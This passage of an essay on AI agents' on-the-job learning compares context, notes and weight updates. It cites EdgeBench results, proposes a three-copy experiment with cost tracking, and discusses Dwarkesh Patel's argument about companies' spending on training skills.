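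Current evidence shows that more context helps. In EdgeBench, Opus 4.8 scored higher with a context window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after 12, even though it could save files in both cases. Sonnet also did better with its full history than with a notepad, which suggests that notes leave out useful details. Neither study included agents whose weights changed, so they don't show whether changing the weights would help more.

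A direct test would give one client's projects to three copies of the same model. The first starts each project with no memory of earlier ones, the second keeps notes and as much history as fits in its context, and the third does the same but also has its weights updated after each project. If the second copy does as well as the third over several hundred projects, notes and context are enough for that kind of work. If it stops improving while the third continues, Patel's side has the better case. A few days of work, as in Ng's test, would probably be too short, because every correction might still fit in the context.

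The tester should separately score lessons that are easy to write down, such as the rule "measure to the plaster", and matters of judgement that aren't, such as what this client considers a clean plan. People usually learn that kind of judgement from many examples. If notes improve the agent's scores on rules but not on judgement, while weight updates improve both, that would support the view that lasting changes to the model are necessary. Giving a human freelancer the same corrections would show how much improvement is reasonable to expect.

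In practice, cost could also decide whether an agent should store corrections as text or learn them by updating its weights. If it stores 500 corrections of 100 tokens each, it has to read 50,000 tokens before every job or search for the corrections it needs. Updating the weights avoids this, but costs money each time and may damage the agent's other abilities. A tester should therefore record the total cost per accepted project, including any training.

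*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* also suggests a way to look for this learning without an experiment. AI companies are paying to train models in particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this training would be pointless if models could soon learn these skills on the job. A sharp fall in such spending would be a sign that models had started to learn at work. Continued spending would be weaker evidence that they can't, because teaching a skill once before release may be cheaper than having thousands of agents each learn it separately.
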